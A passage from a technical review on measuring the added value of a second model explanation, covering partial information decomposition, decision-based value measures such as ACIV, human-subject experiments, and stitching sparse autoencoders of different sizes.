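In both cases, each explanation gives 1 bit and the pair gives 2 bits. But the first pair has 2 bits of unique information, while the second has 1 shared bit and 1 bit of synergy. A reader who understood each explanation but never combined them would know both decisions in the first case and only one in the second.

### A pair worth 0.55 bits

The predictors in the earlier 1-bit example extracted 0.40 bits from the first explanation, 0.50 from the second and 0.55 from both. Shared information minus synergy must then be 0.40 + 0.50 − 0.55 = 0.35 bits. If no part may be negative, the shared part is at least 0.35. It also can't exceed 0.40, the total worth of the weaker explanation. The two extremes look like this:

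| Part | Least shared information | Most shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Unique to the first | 0.05 | 0 |
| Unique to the second | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Synergy | 0 | 0.05 |

Anything in between also satisfies the equations. One evaluator could report that the pair has no synergy, and another, using the same scores, could report that synergy makes up a third of the second explanation's added value of 0.15 bits. Evaluators have to add a definition of shared information to get a single answer.

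### Three definitions of shared information

Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on which is best. Three of the definitions are enough to show what is in dispute.

The simplest measure of shared information is the minimum rule, which sets it equal to the smaller of the two separate worths. It gives 0.40 bits in the example. The rule compares amounts and ignores content, so if one explanation settles form A and the other settles form B, it gives 1 shared bit, although the explanations have nothing in common. Griffith and Ho describe the same fault in Williams and Beer's original measure, which takes the minimum separately for each value of the target.

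Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from unique information instead. They argue that if one source has unique information, there must be some decision in which it leads to better results than the other source. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) explains that for a source to have unique information, someone with access to it must be able to prove that it contains something the other source doesn't.

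To calculate the amount, they hold fixed how the target relates to each explanation separately. They then consider every possible way the two explanations could relate to each other, and take the smallest amount that one could add to the other:

unique₂ = minimum over Q of I_Q(T; E₂ | E₁)

where Q is any joint distribution that keeps those two separate relationships. The result is zero exactly when someone with the first explanation could imitate the second, if necessary by adding random errors. This "imitation rule" can be applied to the 0.55-bit pair if each explanation's errors are equally common for both true answers. The explanations then lead to correct answers 85% and 89% of the time. Someone with the second could imitate the first by reversing about one answer in 20 at random, so the first has no unique information and the shared part is 0.40 bits. If the first explanation sometimes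 settled the target with certainty, the second could not imitate it, and the shared part would be smaller.

The third definition comes from Hi-Fi, a method for measuring the importance of features. *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo, 2026) shows that the information-theoretic version of Hi-Fi always gives the least shared information the equations allow. If the separate worths add up to more than the joint worth, the excess is shared and synergy is zero. Otherwise, the shortfall is synergy and nothing is shared.

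The table gives the shared information, in bits, for five pairs of explanations. In "Two conditions", the model approves a form only if balance and income are both high enough. Each condition holds half of the time, and each explanation reports on one of them. The witnesses from earlier independently report a coin toss, and each is wrong 10% of the time.

| Pair | Possible range | Minimum rule | Imitation rule | Hi-Fi |
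|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.55-bit pair | 0.35–0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| One settles form A, the other form B | 0–1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both settle A, and B requires both | 0–1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two conditions | 0–0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.32–0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Only the imitation rule gives the natural answer for both pairs that concern forms A and B. Hi-Fi fails when both explanations determine A, because it can never find both shared information and synergy in the same pair.

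The last two rows are harder to judge. The witnesses are equally reliable, so under the imitation rule neither has unique information, and the 0.21 bits that the second adds are synergy. This is reasonable because the receiver must hear both to learn whether they agree. Under Hi-Fi, the same 0.21 bits are unique to the second witness, which is also reasonable because the second made a separate observation.

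The row with two conditions illustrates a common objection to the imitation rule. The explanations concern different features and are statistically independent, yet the rule gives them 0.31 bits of shared information. Liardi and colleagues report the criticism that the rule overestimates shared information because it artificially inflates the correlation between sources. Defenders of the rule could reply that the receiver can infer from either "the balance is too low" or "the income is too low" that the model will reject the form.

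The review checks each definition against about 20 desirable properties. Bertschinger and colleagues' definition satisfies 16, more than any other. This count weights all properties equally, but one of the 16 matters a great deal for explanations, namely that independent sources revealing separate parts of a target should share no information about it. The minimum rule lacks this property, but it works for any number of explanations and requires only their scores. The imitation rule works for only two explanations and requires the full relationship between each one and the target.

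For a single pair, the imitation rule seems the better default. If the first explanation has no unique information under this rule, an ideal receiver with only the second can do at least as well on any decision about the target as one with only the first. *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (Venkatesh, Gurushankar and Schamberg, 2023) extends this to amounts above zero, showing that unique information limits how much a receiver can lose by relying on the other source instead.

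#### Shared information does not add up across questions

Even a good definition leaves some difficulties. Suppose again that one explanation settles form A and the other settles form B. An evaluator who starts with A finds no shared information about it, because only the first explanation helps. Once the receiver knows A, only the second explanation helps with B, so the total shared information is zero.

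But the evaluator could instead start by asking whether the two decisions match. Neither explanation alone helps answer that, so they share no information about it. Once the receiver knows whether the decisions match, either explanation is enough to resolve the remaining uncertainty. This gives 1 shared bit for the same pair and the same two forms.

Liardi and colleagues prove that any definition meeting Williams and Beer's basic requirements must break the rule that would make such totals agree. An evaluator with several questions can decompose the information about all of them at once or report each one separately, but shouldn't add up the shared parts across questions.

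### Conclusions that hold under every definition

Van Santen and colleagues give a formula for how far definitions that allow no negative parts can disagree. The largest possible disagreement about any part is the smallest of four numbers: the worth of each explanation alone and the amount each adds after the other. For the 0.55-bit pair, these are 0.40, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.15 bits, so the definitions can differ by at most 0.05 bits. In the XOR case, each explanation alone is worth zero, so the definitions must agree, and all of them give 1 bit of synergy.

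An evaluator can calculate this limit before choosing a definition. In the earlier example, it takes about 1,000 test cases to distinguish 0.05 bits from zero. With fewer, sampling error is likely to be a bigger problem than the choice of definition.

Both added values are the same under any of these definitions. The explanations in the 0.55-bit pair must also share at least 0.35 bits, and the second must have at least 0.10 bits of unique information because its separate worth is 0.10 bits higher than the first's.

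The choice of definition determines whether the first explanation has any unique information and whether the pair has any synergy. Synergy is certain only when the pair is worth more than the two explanations' separate worths added together. With the two conditions, for example, each explanation is worth 0.31 bits and the pair is worth 0.81 bits, so there are at least 0.19 bits of synergy.

The choice of which explanations to show doesn't depend on the definition either. For an ideal receiver, it depends only on the three worths and the effort of reading them. The decomposition is more useful for finding out why a pair works, and whether the pair's value depends on the reader combining the two explanations.

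Some definitions do allow negative parts, which their supporters interpret as misinformation. These limits don't apply to them.

### Two premises and a claim

The closest published parallel to a pair of explanations may be a pair of premises in an argument. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, studied 325 claims from student essays, each supported by exactly two premises. They measured how much better the language model LLaMA 3.2-3B predicted a claim's words when given one premise, the other, or both. They then applied the minimum rule to each claim.

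On average, the two premises had 0.63 bits per token of shared information about the claim, 0.20 and 0.19 bits of unique information, and 0.32 bits of synergy. In one example, the claim was about protecting endangered animals. A premise about methods of caring for animals had 2.08 bits of unique information, while one about agriculture and the economy made the claim slightly harder to predict.

Goodall and colleagues also compared the two premises' text embeddings and found that shared information correlated with their cosine similarity at only r = 0.23, so similarity accounted for about 5% of its variation. If the same holds for explanations, a text-similarity score is a poor substitute for measuring shared information.

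The synergy result is much weaker. Goodall and colleagues report averages of 0.84 and 0.82 bits for the separate premises and 1.34 bits for the pair, well below the sum of 1.66. The pair exceeded the sum for only 32% of the claims. Yet they interpret the result as evidence that two premises together provide more information than the sum of their separate contributions. Under the minimum rule, synergy is positive whenever the pair provides more information than the better premise. Hi-Fi's rule, applied to these averages, would give no synergy.

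Other choices changed the synergy too:

- A second definition, based on whether the premises change the prediction in the same direction, reduced average synergy from 0.32 to 0.15 bits. Its estimates of shared information correlated with those of the minimum rule at 0.90.
- When the researchers hid a premise from the model instead of deleting it, average synergy fell to −0.09, because the hidden text still shifted the position of the claim.
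- With LLaMA, shared information exceeded synergy. With two other language models, synergy was larger, at 1.21 bits against 0.17 for Phi-3-mini and 0.81 against 0.30 for Mistral-7B.

Premises taken at random from other essays had more synergy (0.51 bits) than the real ones (0.32 bits). Goodall and colleagues explain that unrelated premises provide little information separately, so the minimum rule counts any general help the model gets from reading two texts as synergy. This is plausible, but it also means that the 0.32 bits are not evidence that the real premises fit together. The result for shared information is more reliable, because real premises had more of it than random ones in all three models.

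The study also suggests diminishing returns from further sources. The joint worth fell short of the sum of the separate worths by 0.34 bits per token with two premises, 0.87 with three and 1.41 with four. Goodall and colleagues did not attempt a full decomposition for the larger groups, since it would have 18 parts for three sources and 166 for four.

### Repeated steps in a language model's reasoning

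Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, used the imitation rule to find repetition in the reasoning that language models write before they answer. The target is the final answer, the first source is all the earlier steps, and the second source is the current step. Their repetition index is

shared − η × max(unique to the current step, synergy)

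where η is at least 1. A positive value marks the step as repetitive.

For the 0.55-bit pair with η = 1, the index is 0.30 if the shared part is 0.40 bits and 0.20 if it is 0.35 bits. Both values are positive, so the second explanation counts as repetitive even though it adds 0.15 bits. A positive index therefore means that an explanation mostly repeats the first but can still add information.

Estimating information requires frequencies, which a single piece of reasoning can't provide. Halder and colleagues therefore had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They converted the steps and answers into embeddings, sorted each set into 10 clusters, and counted how often the clusters occurred together.

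They tested the index on maths solutions in which annotators had marked the redundant steps. It classified 61.9% of steps correctly, compared with 51.6% for cosine similarity and 48.4% for a measure of information gain. This is some evidence that the decomposition detects repetition that text similarity misses, though the index misclassified more than a third of the steps.

The clustering may be part of the reason. Three variables with 10 clusters each have 1,000 possible combinations, far more than 50 rewritten problems can cover. In a separate check on one problem, increasing the number of clusters from 10 to 20 raised the synergy between a step and its predecessors from 0.12 to 0.34 bits, although the largest of the four parts stayed the same. The rise may reflect finer detail or just sparser counts.

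### Applying the method to explanations of a model

Researchers have used partial information decomposition to study subjects such as fairness, image generators and vision-language models, but no published study appears to have applied it to two explanations of the same model. The results on premises and reasoning steps therefore only suggest what might hold for a pair of explanations such as an attribution and a counterfactual.

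An evaluator who has trained predictors on no explanation, on each explanation alone and on both could easily calculate the possible range from the three worths. The limits follow from arithmetic, so they also hold for restricted predictors, as long as the pair scores no worse than either explanation alone.

The imitation rule would take more work because it requires knowing how often each explanation occurs with each answer. The evaluator would first have to sort the explanations into a few categories, such as "balance lowered the score most". The evaluator should then repeat the analysis with coarser and finer categories and report only the conclusions that stay the same.

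## Measuring what a second explanation adds to decisions

Information has practical value only if it changes what the receiver does. Suppose an employee reviews the bank model's lending decisions and accepts or overrides each one. The model is right about 80% of applicants, so she starts with a belief of 0.8 that any given output is right. An explanation lowers that belief to 0.7 for half of the outputs and raises it to 0.9 for the other half. It carries about 0.05 bits of information, because her average uncertainty falls from 0.722 to 0.675 bits. But if accepting a wrong output is as bad as overriding a right one, she should accept any output that is more likely right than wrong. She accepts every output with or without the explanation, so it has no value for her decisions.

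### The best achievable payoff

To score explanations by decisions, the evaluator specifies the possible states of the world, the actions open to the receiver, and a payoff for each combination of the two. For the reviewer, the state is whether an output is right or wrong, and the actions are to accept it or override it. She earns 1 for accepting a right output or overriding a wrong one, and 0 otherwise, so her average payoff is her accuracy. The best achievable payoff with an explanation E is

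R(E) = average over e of [maximum over a of the average payoff from action a when E = e]

and the added value of a second explanation is R(E₁, E₂) − R(E₁).

Suppose that the first explanation looks suspicious for 10 of every 100 outputs, and that 8 of those 10 are wrong. The best policy is to override the 10 and accept the other 90, of which 78 are right. That gives 78 + 8 = 86 correct decisions. With made-up figures for the other cases, the full comparison might be:

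| What the reviewer has | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's output only | 0.80 |
| First explanation | 0.86 |
| Second explanation | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.89 |

The second explanation is worth 0.08 by itself but adds only 0.03 after the first. In the reverse order, the first adds 0.01. These figures assume a reviewer who knows how often the model is wrong after each kind of explanation but doesn't have the application form. (An ideal reviewer with the form as well would gain nothing from either explanation.)

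Two sources can also be complementary for a decision when they look partly redundant in bits. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of patients. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and their errors are independent. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two. If the doctor treats only above 50%, a single source never changes the decision and so has no value, but the two together do. In bits, each flag is informative by itself, and the second adds less than it would alone. Two explanations could work the same way for a reviewer who needs strong evidence before overriding the model.

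### Agent-complementary information value

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, apply the same subtraction to information that someone may already have used. They define the agent-complementary information value (ACIV) of a signal V over the decisions D of an agent, which can be a person, a program or a team:

ACIV(V; D) = R(D, V) − R(D)

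R(D) is the best payoff for someone who sees only the agent's decisions and knows how they relate to the truth. The idea is that any information an agent uses will eventually show up as variation in its decisions. A low ACIV therefore means that the signal is irrelevant to the task or that the agent already uses it.

To measure what a second explanation (E₂) adds to a first (E₁), the evaluator replaces D with E₁ and V with E₂. The evaluator can do this because the method treats decisions as another signal. An earlier paper, *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), defines the same difference for any two signals.

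The estimate starts like conditional probing, with one program trained to predict the state from the first explanation and another trained on both. The evaluator then turns their predictions into decisions:

1. For each test case, find the action with the highest expected payoff under each program's probabilities.
2. Look up what the two actions earn in the true state, and subtract the payoff of the program with one explanation from that of the program with both.
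3. Average the differences.

The first of these steps assumes the probabilities are accurate, so the programs must be well calibrated. For example, events they give a probability of 0.6 should happen about 60% of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that poor calibration can lower the estimate by at most twice the payoff range times the average calibration error, compared with the best recoding of the programs' decisions. In their chest X-ray data, the average calibration errors ran from 0.026 to 0.039, so the limit is 0.05 to 0.08 when payoffs range from 0 to 1. The estimated value of the X-rays also varied with the kind of predictor, and the three kinds gave 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108. An evaluator who finds an added value of 0.03 should therefore check it with more than one kind of predictor.

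Another baseline is the decisions people made after seeing the first explanation. ACIV then measures how much the second explanation could add to what people got from the first, which may be much less than the first contains. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with a model's predictions. The predictions contained about 65% of the available information value, but the decisions people made with them contained only about 30%. A second display that just repeated the predictions would therefore have a substantial ACIV if the baseline were those decisions, but none if the baseline were the predictions themselves. For this reason, a report of ACIV should state the baseline.

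### Averaging over orders when neither explanation comes first

A reviewer who sees both explanations on one screen has no natural first one. Both papers on information value handle this with the Shapley value, the averaging rule that SHAP applies to features. It averages each explanation's added value over every order in which the explanations could arrive. For two explanations, the share of the second is

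φ(E₂) = ½[R(E₂) − R(∅)] + ½[R(E₁, E₂) − R(E₁)]

where R(∅) is the best payoff with neither. In the reviewer's case, the second explanation gets (0.08 + 0.03)/2 = 0.055 and the first gets (0.06 + 0.01)/2 = 0.035. The shares add up to the total gain of 0.09.

Shapley shares divide the credit for a pair of explanations, but they are a poor guide to whether to add the second one. If the second were an exact copy of the first, each would get a share of 0.03, although neither adds anything to the other.

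The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of explanations. Guo and colleagues offer a faster method that repeatedly picks the signal that adds most to those already chosen. For the reviewer, it picks the second explanation, which adds 0.08, and then the first, which adds another 0.01. The method can fail with an XOR pair, because each explanation adds zero at the first step, and an evaluator who stopped there would miss the pair's value.

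### Testing many payoff functions

The explanation that moved the reviewer's belief to 0.7 or 0.9 was worthless only because both mistakes were equally bad. Suppose accepting a right output earns 1, accepting a wrong one loses 3, and overriding earns 0. The reviewer should now accept only when her belief is above 0.75. Without the explanation, she accepts everything and earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average. With it, she accepts only the outputs at 0.9, which earn 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 each. Her average over all outputs is then 0.3, so the explanation is now worth 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

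An evaluator who doesn't know the costs can test every possible threshold. When there are only two states, any payoff function is equivalent to a weighted mix of simple decisions, each with two actions and one threshold μ where the best action changes. The value of an explanation at that threshold is proportional to

average of max(p − μ, 0) − max(p̄ − μ, 0)

where p is the belief after the explanation and p̄ the belief before it. For the reviewer's explanation, this is zero up to a threshold of 0.7, rises to 0.05 at 0.8 and returns to zero at 0.9. A measurement in bits combines the values at all thresholds, so it can be positive even when the value at the reviewer's own threshold is zero.

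To compare two candidates for the second explanation, the evaluator calculates how much each adds to the first explanation at every threshold. If one candidate adds at least as much as the other at every threshold, it is the better choice however much each kind of error matters. Guo and colleagues used this test on five image models that could assist radiologists, with thresholds 0.01 apart. VisionTransformer added more to the radiologists' reports than the other four models at every threshold.

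In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues propose a worst-case score, the lowest value over all thresholds from 0 to 1. As they define it, this score is always zero, because no information can change the best action at a threshold of exactly 0 or 1. The evaluator can fix this by including only thresholds that real receivers might have.

### The house-price experiment

To test ACIV on people, Guo and colleagues ran a preregistered online experiment in which 421 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa. Participants first made their estimates from six features, then revised them after seeing a model's predictions. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and the quality of the materials, by labelling them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaling their values, so people could make little use of them.

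One model used all six features, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's inputs so that the two had nearly equal average errors, 14.3% and 14.5%. But the six-feature model could help the participants more, with an ACIV of 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the other model.

Some participants saw only the predictions, some also saw SHAP values, and some saw SHAP values with certain features highlighted. The highlights came from a new method, ILIV-SHAP. Where SHAP divides a prediction among the features, ILIV-SHAP divides the value that the prediction adds to human judgement:

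φᵢ = Shapley average of [ILIV(prediction with feature i) − ILIV(prediction without feature i)]

ILIV, the instance-level version of ACIV, measures how much an ideal receiver who already has human estimates could gain from a particular prediction. The researchers calculated it using estimates they had collected from other people before the experiment. They highlighted a feature if its share of the ILIV was worth at least $0.25 of a participant's bonus.

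The table shows how many percentage points the average error fell between a participant's first and second estimates:

| Model | Prediction only | SHAP | SHAP and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features (high ACIV) | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four features (low ACIV) | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

If SHAP is the first explanation and the highlights are the second, the highlights added 1.06 points with the six-feature model and subtracted 0.91 with the four-feature model. SHAP alone made almost no difference with either. The highlights may have done harm with the four-feature model because it used only features that people could already interpret, so drawing attention to them may have led people to count the same information twice.

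For the six-feature model, the highlights had a significant advantage over both SHAP (p = 0.002) and the prediction alone (p = 0.010). These tests treat every answer as independent, but each participant gave 12, so the true p-values are probably larger.

The evidence that ACIV can identify the more helpful model is weaker. Over all three groups, errors fell by 6.24 points with the six-feature model and 5.96 with the four-feature one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the four-feature model did slightly better. The paper also compares four tasks from an earlier study, in which 1,088 people revised their judgements after getting advice from a model. The two tasks with the highest ACIV also had the largest improvements, but of the other two, the one with the higher ACIV had the smaller improvement.

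Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they built complementarity into the design as a proof of concept. They hid the meaning of two features, which guaranteed that one model would have something to add, and they knew what it was. A bank, by contrast, would have to use a record of its reviewers' decisions to estimate what they overlook.

### Theoretical, human-complementary and behavioural value

The experiment involves two different quantities, what people could gain and what they did gain. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of value:

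| Kind of value | Who makes the decision | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | An ideal agent | With the features of each case, and without them |
| Human-complementary | An ideal agent who has a person's judgement | With the features as well, and without them |
| Behavioural | Real people | With the explanation, and without it |

For a house-price task with three features, the theoretical value was 24.2 percentage points of error and the human-complementary value was 9, so people's own estimates already contained much of the relevant information. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating both values before running an experiment. If either is small, an explanation can do little to help by drawing out information about individual cases.

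Both definitions use the features instead of the explanation, because explanations help people mainly by making the features easier to use. They therefore give the same upper limit for every explanation of the same cases and cannot rank two of them. The theoretical value that a second explanation adds is R(E₁, E₂) − R(E₁). To measure the behavioural value it adds, the evaluator compares people who have both explanations with people who have only the first.

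Either of these two added values can be larger. If "misuse" is the gap between the best achievable payoff and the payoff that people actually get, then

behavioural added value = theoretical added value + misuse of E₁ alone − misuse of the pair

Suppose that real reviewers reach an accuracy of 0.81 with the first explanation, when 0.86 is possible, and 0.87 with both, when 0.89 is possible. The second explanation raises their accuracy by 0.06, twice its theoretical added value of 0.03. The extra 0.03 comes from a drop in misuse from 0.05 to 0.02. An explanation that is nearly redundant in theory could therefore still be useful.

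A second explanation can also increase misuse. Amin and colleagues study "correlation neglect", in which people treat overlapping sources as independent. Suppose the first explanation raises the probability that an output is wrong from 0.2 to 0.4, and the second repeats the first. A reviewer who counts the same evidence twice arrives at 0.64 and overrides the output, even though it has a 60% chance of being correct. The second explanation makes her decisions worse, although its theoretical added value is zero.

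A content-moderation study shows how far the two kinds of value can diverge. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to pick out findings in a text that complement an existing recommendation. They then had 232 people judge whether conversations were toxic, starting from the verdict of one group of annotators. People were right 60.9% of the time with the findings, compared with 49.8% when they had only the conversation and the verdict. Direct predictions from another trained model had the highest theoretical value of any aid in the study, but people who saw them were right only 48.2% of the time, no better than with neither aid.

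### Better decisions without better understanding

A drawback of judging explanations by decisions is that people may decide better without understanding the model any better. In one study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people judged whether reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some explanations highlighted the ten words with the most weight in the model, and others highlighted ten random words. Random highlights contain no information about how the model works, but they might still improve decisions, for example by making people read more carefully.

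For measuring added value, the random highlights are most useful as a control. Any gain that they also produce can't come from which words are marked, so they play the same role as shuffled explanations in tests with trained predictors. An evaluator could likewise compare a real second explanation with a random one in the same format. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), considers the pragmatic view that this difference doesn't matter, because even meaningless explanations have value if they lead to better decisions.

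Guo and colleagues make a stronger argument for judging explanations by the decisions people make with them. Researchers often justify explanation methods by the "understanding" they provide without defining it, then test properties such as faithfulness to the model. But a faithful explanation may not be one that anyone can use. To specify a decision, researchers must name the user, the choice and the consequences of mistakes, which gives them a claim that an experiment can refute.

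The goal of such a decision problem can be understanding. *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the example of Anne, who has a false belief about her loan application and needs to learn that the digits of her salary were transposed in it. An evaluator could treat the cause of the rejection as the state and Anne's answer as the action, and reward a correct answer. Random highlights would then score no better than chance. For developers, Guo and colleagues consider rewarding them for correctly identifying concepts a model has learned, but find it more convincing to reward the resulting improvements they make to the model. That preference is reasonable for a developer who has a model to fix, but it isn't a reason to exclude decision problems for people like Anne, who just want to know what happened.

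An explanation's value is harder to measure when the payoff itself is wrong or incomplete. A reader of Hullman's post imagines a loan officer who learns that the model rejected an applicant because being transgender makes her job less secure, and who approves the loan because he objects to that reason. If the payoff counts only repayments, the explanation may have lowered his score even though he used it as he should. Another reader points out that professionals who are liable for their decisions may refuse to use a model they cannot review, however accurate it is. Hullman agrees that a fuller account should cover explanations whose value lies outside the specified decision problem. An evaluator can add some of these concerns to the payoff, for example by penalising decisions that rely on a forbidden reason, but only after recognising that they matter.

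## Measuring what a second tool adds to the study of a model's internals

Researchers have many tools for studying the inside of a language model, and a second tool can repeat what the first one found, just as a second explanation can. The added-value formula still applies, with the tools' outputs as the explanations. A target is hard to find, though, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses. Researchers have used substitutes instead, ranging from the model's activations to behaviours they planted in it.

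### Inserting one SAE's features into another

Suppose a researcher has an SAE with 768 features and trains another with 1,536 on the same activations. The larger one might contain concepts that the smaller one lacks, or it might only divide the same concepts more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases with a method called SAE stitching, which inserts a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one and tests whether the smaller one then reconstructs the activations better or worse.

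An SAE's copy of the activations is a sum:

x′ = b + Σ hᵢwᵢ

where hᵢ is the strength of feature i on the text in question, wᵢ is the feature's direction (a fixed list of numbers that the SAE adds in proportion to the strength), and b is a constant. A stitched SAE adds up chosen features from both SAEs:

x′ = b* + Σ hᵢwᵢ (features from the smaller SAE) + Σ hⱼwⱼ (features from the larger SAE)

where b* is the average of the two constants, weighted by how many features come from each SAE. The score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x′‖², averaged over many texts.

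For example, suppose the activations contain 10 units in some direction. If the smaller SAE supplies none, the squared error in that direction is 100, and inserting a feature that supplies 9 reduces it to 1. If the smaller SAE already supplies 8, the squared error is 4, and inserting the same feature raises the total to 17 and the squared error to 49. The change in error therefore suggests whether the feature adds new information (the error falls) or duplicates what the smaller SAE already has (the error rises).

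Neither a fall nor a rise in error is conclusive. If the smaller SAE supplies 3 units, the insertion brings the total to 12 and the error falls from 49 to 4, even though both SAEs represent the same thing. The error in a direction falls whenever the inserted feature supplies less than twice what was missing. A rise doesn't prove that the feature is useless either, because adding the feature counts any duplicated content twice, whereas an ideal receiver could discard the duplicate.

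Leask and colleagues tried this on eight SAEs for the language model GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. One feature of the 1,536-feature SAE responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE. When this feature is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.589 higher than when it is inactive, while the larger SAE's error is only 0.293 higher. These texts are therefore somewhat harder for both SAEs to reconstruct, but the smaller SAE is also missing something about them.

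### How well cosine similarity predicts the effect

Testing every combination of features would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort the features in advance by cosine similarity. For each feature in the larger SAE, they find the feature in the smaller one with the most similar direction. They classify the larger SAE's feature as new if that similarity is below a threshold and as a duplicate if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B.

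An earlier post by two of the same researchers, Bussmann and Leask (2024), *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the counts for one pair. They inserted each of the 1,536 features into the 768-feature SAE, one at a time:

| Highest cosine similarity | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or below | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The 0.7 threshold correctly predicts whether the error will rise or fall for 1,226 of the 1,536 features, or 80%. Always guessing that it will fall would be right 59% of the time. Of the features below the threshold, 96% reduced the error, so low similarity is a very good sign of new information. High similarity is much weaker evidence of duplication, because nearly a third of the features above the threshold also reduced the error. Discarding them all would lose 281 of the 909 features that improved the smaller SAE.

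The 80% figure is also slightly inflated, since Bussmann and Leask picked the threshold after looking at these results. They call the choice somewhat arbitrary. The threshold doesn't carry over between models, because a feature with a similarity of 0.5 counts as new in GPT-2 but as a duplicate in Gemma, where the threshold is lower. A researcher with a new pair of SAEs therefore has to run at least some insertions to find where the effect changes sign.

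Cosine similarity can also make a redundant feature look new. Suppose a feature in the larger SAE is an equal blend of three features in the smaller one, with directions at right angles to each other. Its similarity to each of them is 1/√3, or about 0.58, so it counts as new. But if the smaller SAE already reconstructs all three parts, the blend adds nothing, and inserting it raises the error. Only 29 low-similarity features raised the error in the GPT-2 pair, so such cases were rare there.

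### Swapping duplicates

A researcher who wants to use both SAEs can't simply add the duplicates, but can exchange them. Leask and colleagues link a feature in the smaller SAE to one in the larger whenever their similarity is above the threshold. Features linked directly or through others form a group. The researchers then replace the smaller SAE's members of a group with the larger SAE's members. The simplest group is a broad feature and the two narrower ones it has split into.

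They moved step by step from the 768-feature SAE to one with 12,288 features by first adding the new features and then swapping the groups. Adding features reduced the error but increased the number of features active at the same time. Most individual swaps raised the error slightly, but almost all reduced the number of active features, which was the benefit of the larger SAE in those cases.

Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein" SAEs by collecting the new features from SAEs of several sizes. One with 40,214 features reconstructed the activations better than an ordinary SAE with 98,304. But the gains from inserting single features can't simply be summed, because the "new" features can still overlap with each other, with similarities as high as 0.7. The combined SAE began to get worse once it drew on too many sizes, and they had to retrain the directions to correct this.

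### SAEs that differ only in their random seed

Two SAEs with the same size and data still differ by chance, because training starts from random numbers. A researcher needs to know how large this difference is before concluding that a larger SAE adds something because of its size. For GPT-2 SAEs of equal size, Leask and colleagues found that 94% of features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. In the comparison between SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, only 57% of the larger SAE's features had such a counterpart. The difference in size therefore seems to have an effect well beyond chance.

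That baseline can be far lower. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B that differed only in the random seed, and just 30% of the features were shared. SAEs trained with a penalty like the α‖h‖₁ term were more stable across seeds than the TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. The GPT-2 SAEs were much smaller and used the penalty, which may explain most of the gap between 94% and 30%.

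A second SAE may add little new information even if 70% of its features differ from those of the first. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated, for each feature, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independently trained SAE. They found that the stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing the activations and for the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare details of wording.

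Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable features cover the same small region of the activations in every run, so these features are not just noise. Each SAE divides that region differently, and matching features one by one counts these as differences. A researcher comparing two seeds should therefore also check whether groups of features cover the same directions. If they do, the second SAE repeats more of the first than the 30% suggests.

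### Why better reconstruction need not mean better understanding

Stitching measures added value only for reconstructing activations, which few people want to know for their own sake. A tool that returned the activations unchanged would have zero error and explain nothing. The error is informative only because an SAE must use few features at a time, and combining SAEs can change that number. A Frankenstein SAE with 10,485 features had about 110 active at once, compared with 44 for an ordinary SAE of similar size. The extra active features account for part of its lower error, and they would give a reader more than twice as many features to examine for each word.

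Larger SAEs also contain features that combine existing concepts, which reduces the number of features needed for an input without adding new concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one might learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one. To look for such combinations in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature SAE. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts related to science, fame, Germany and a few other things, including words that start with a capital E.

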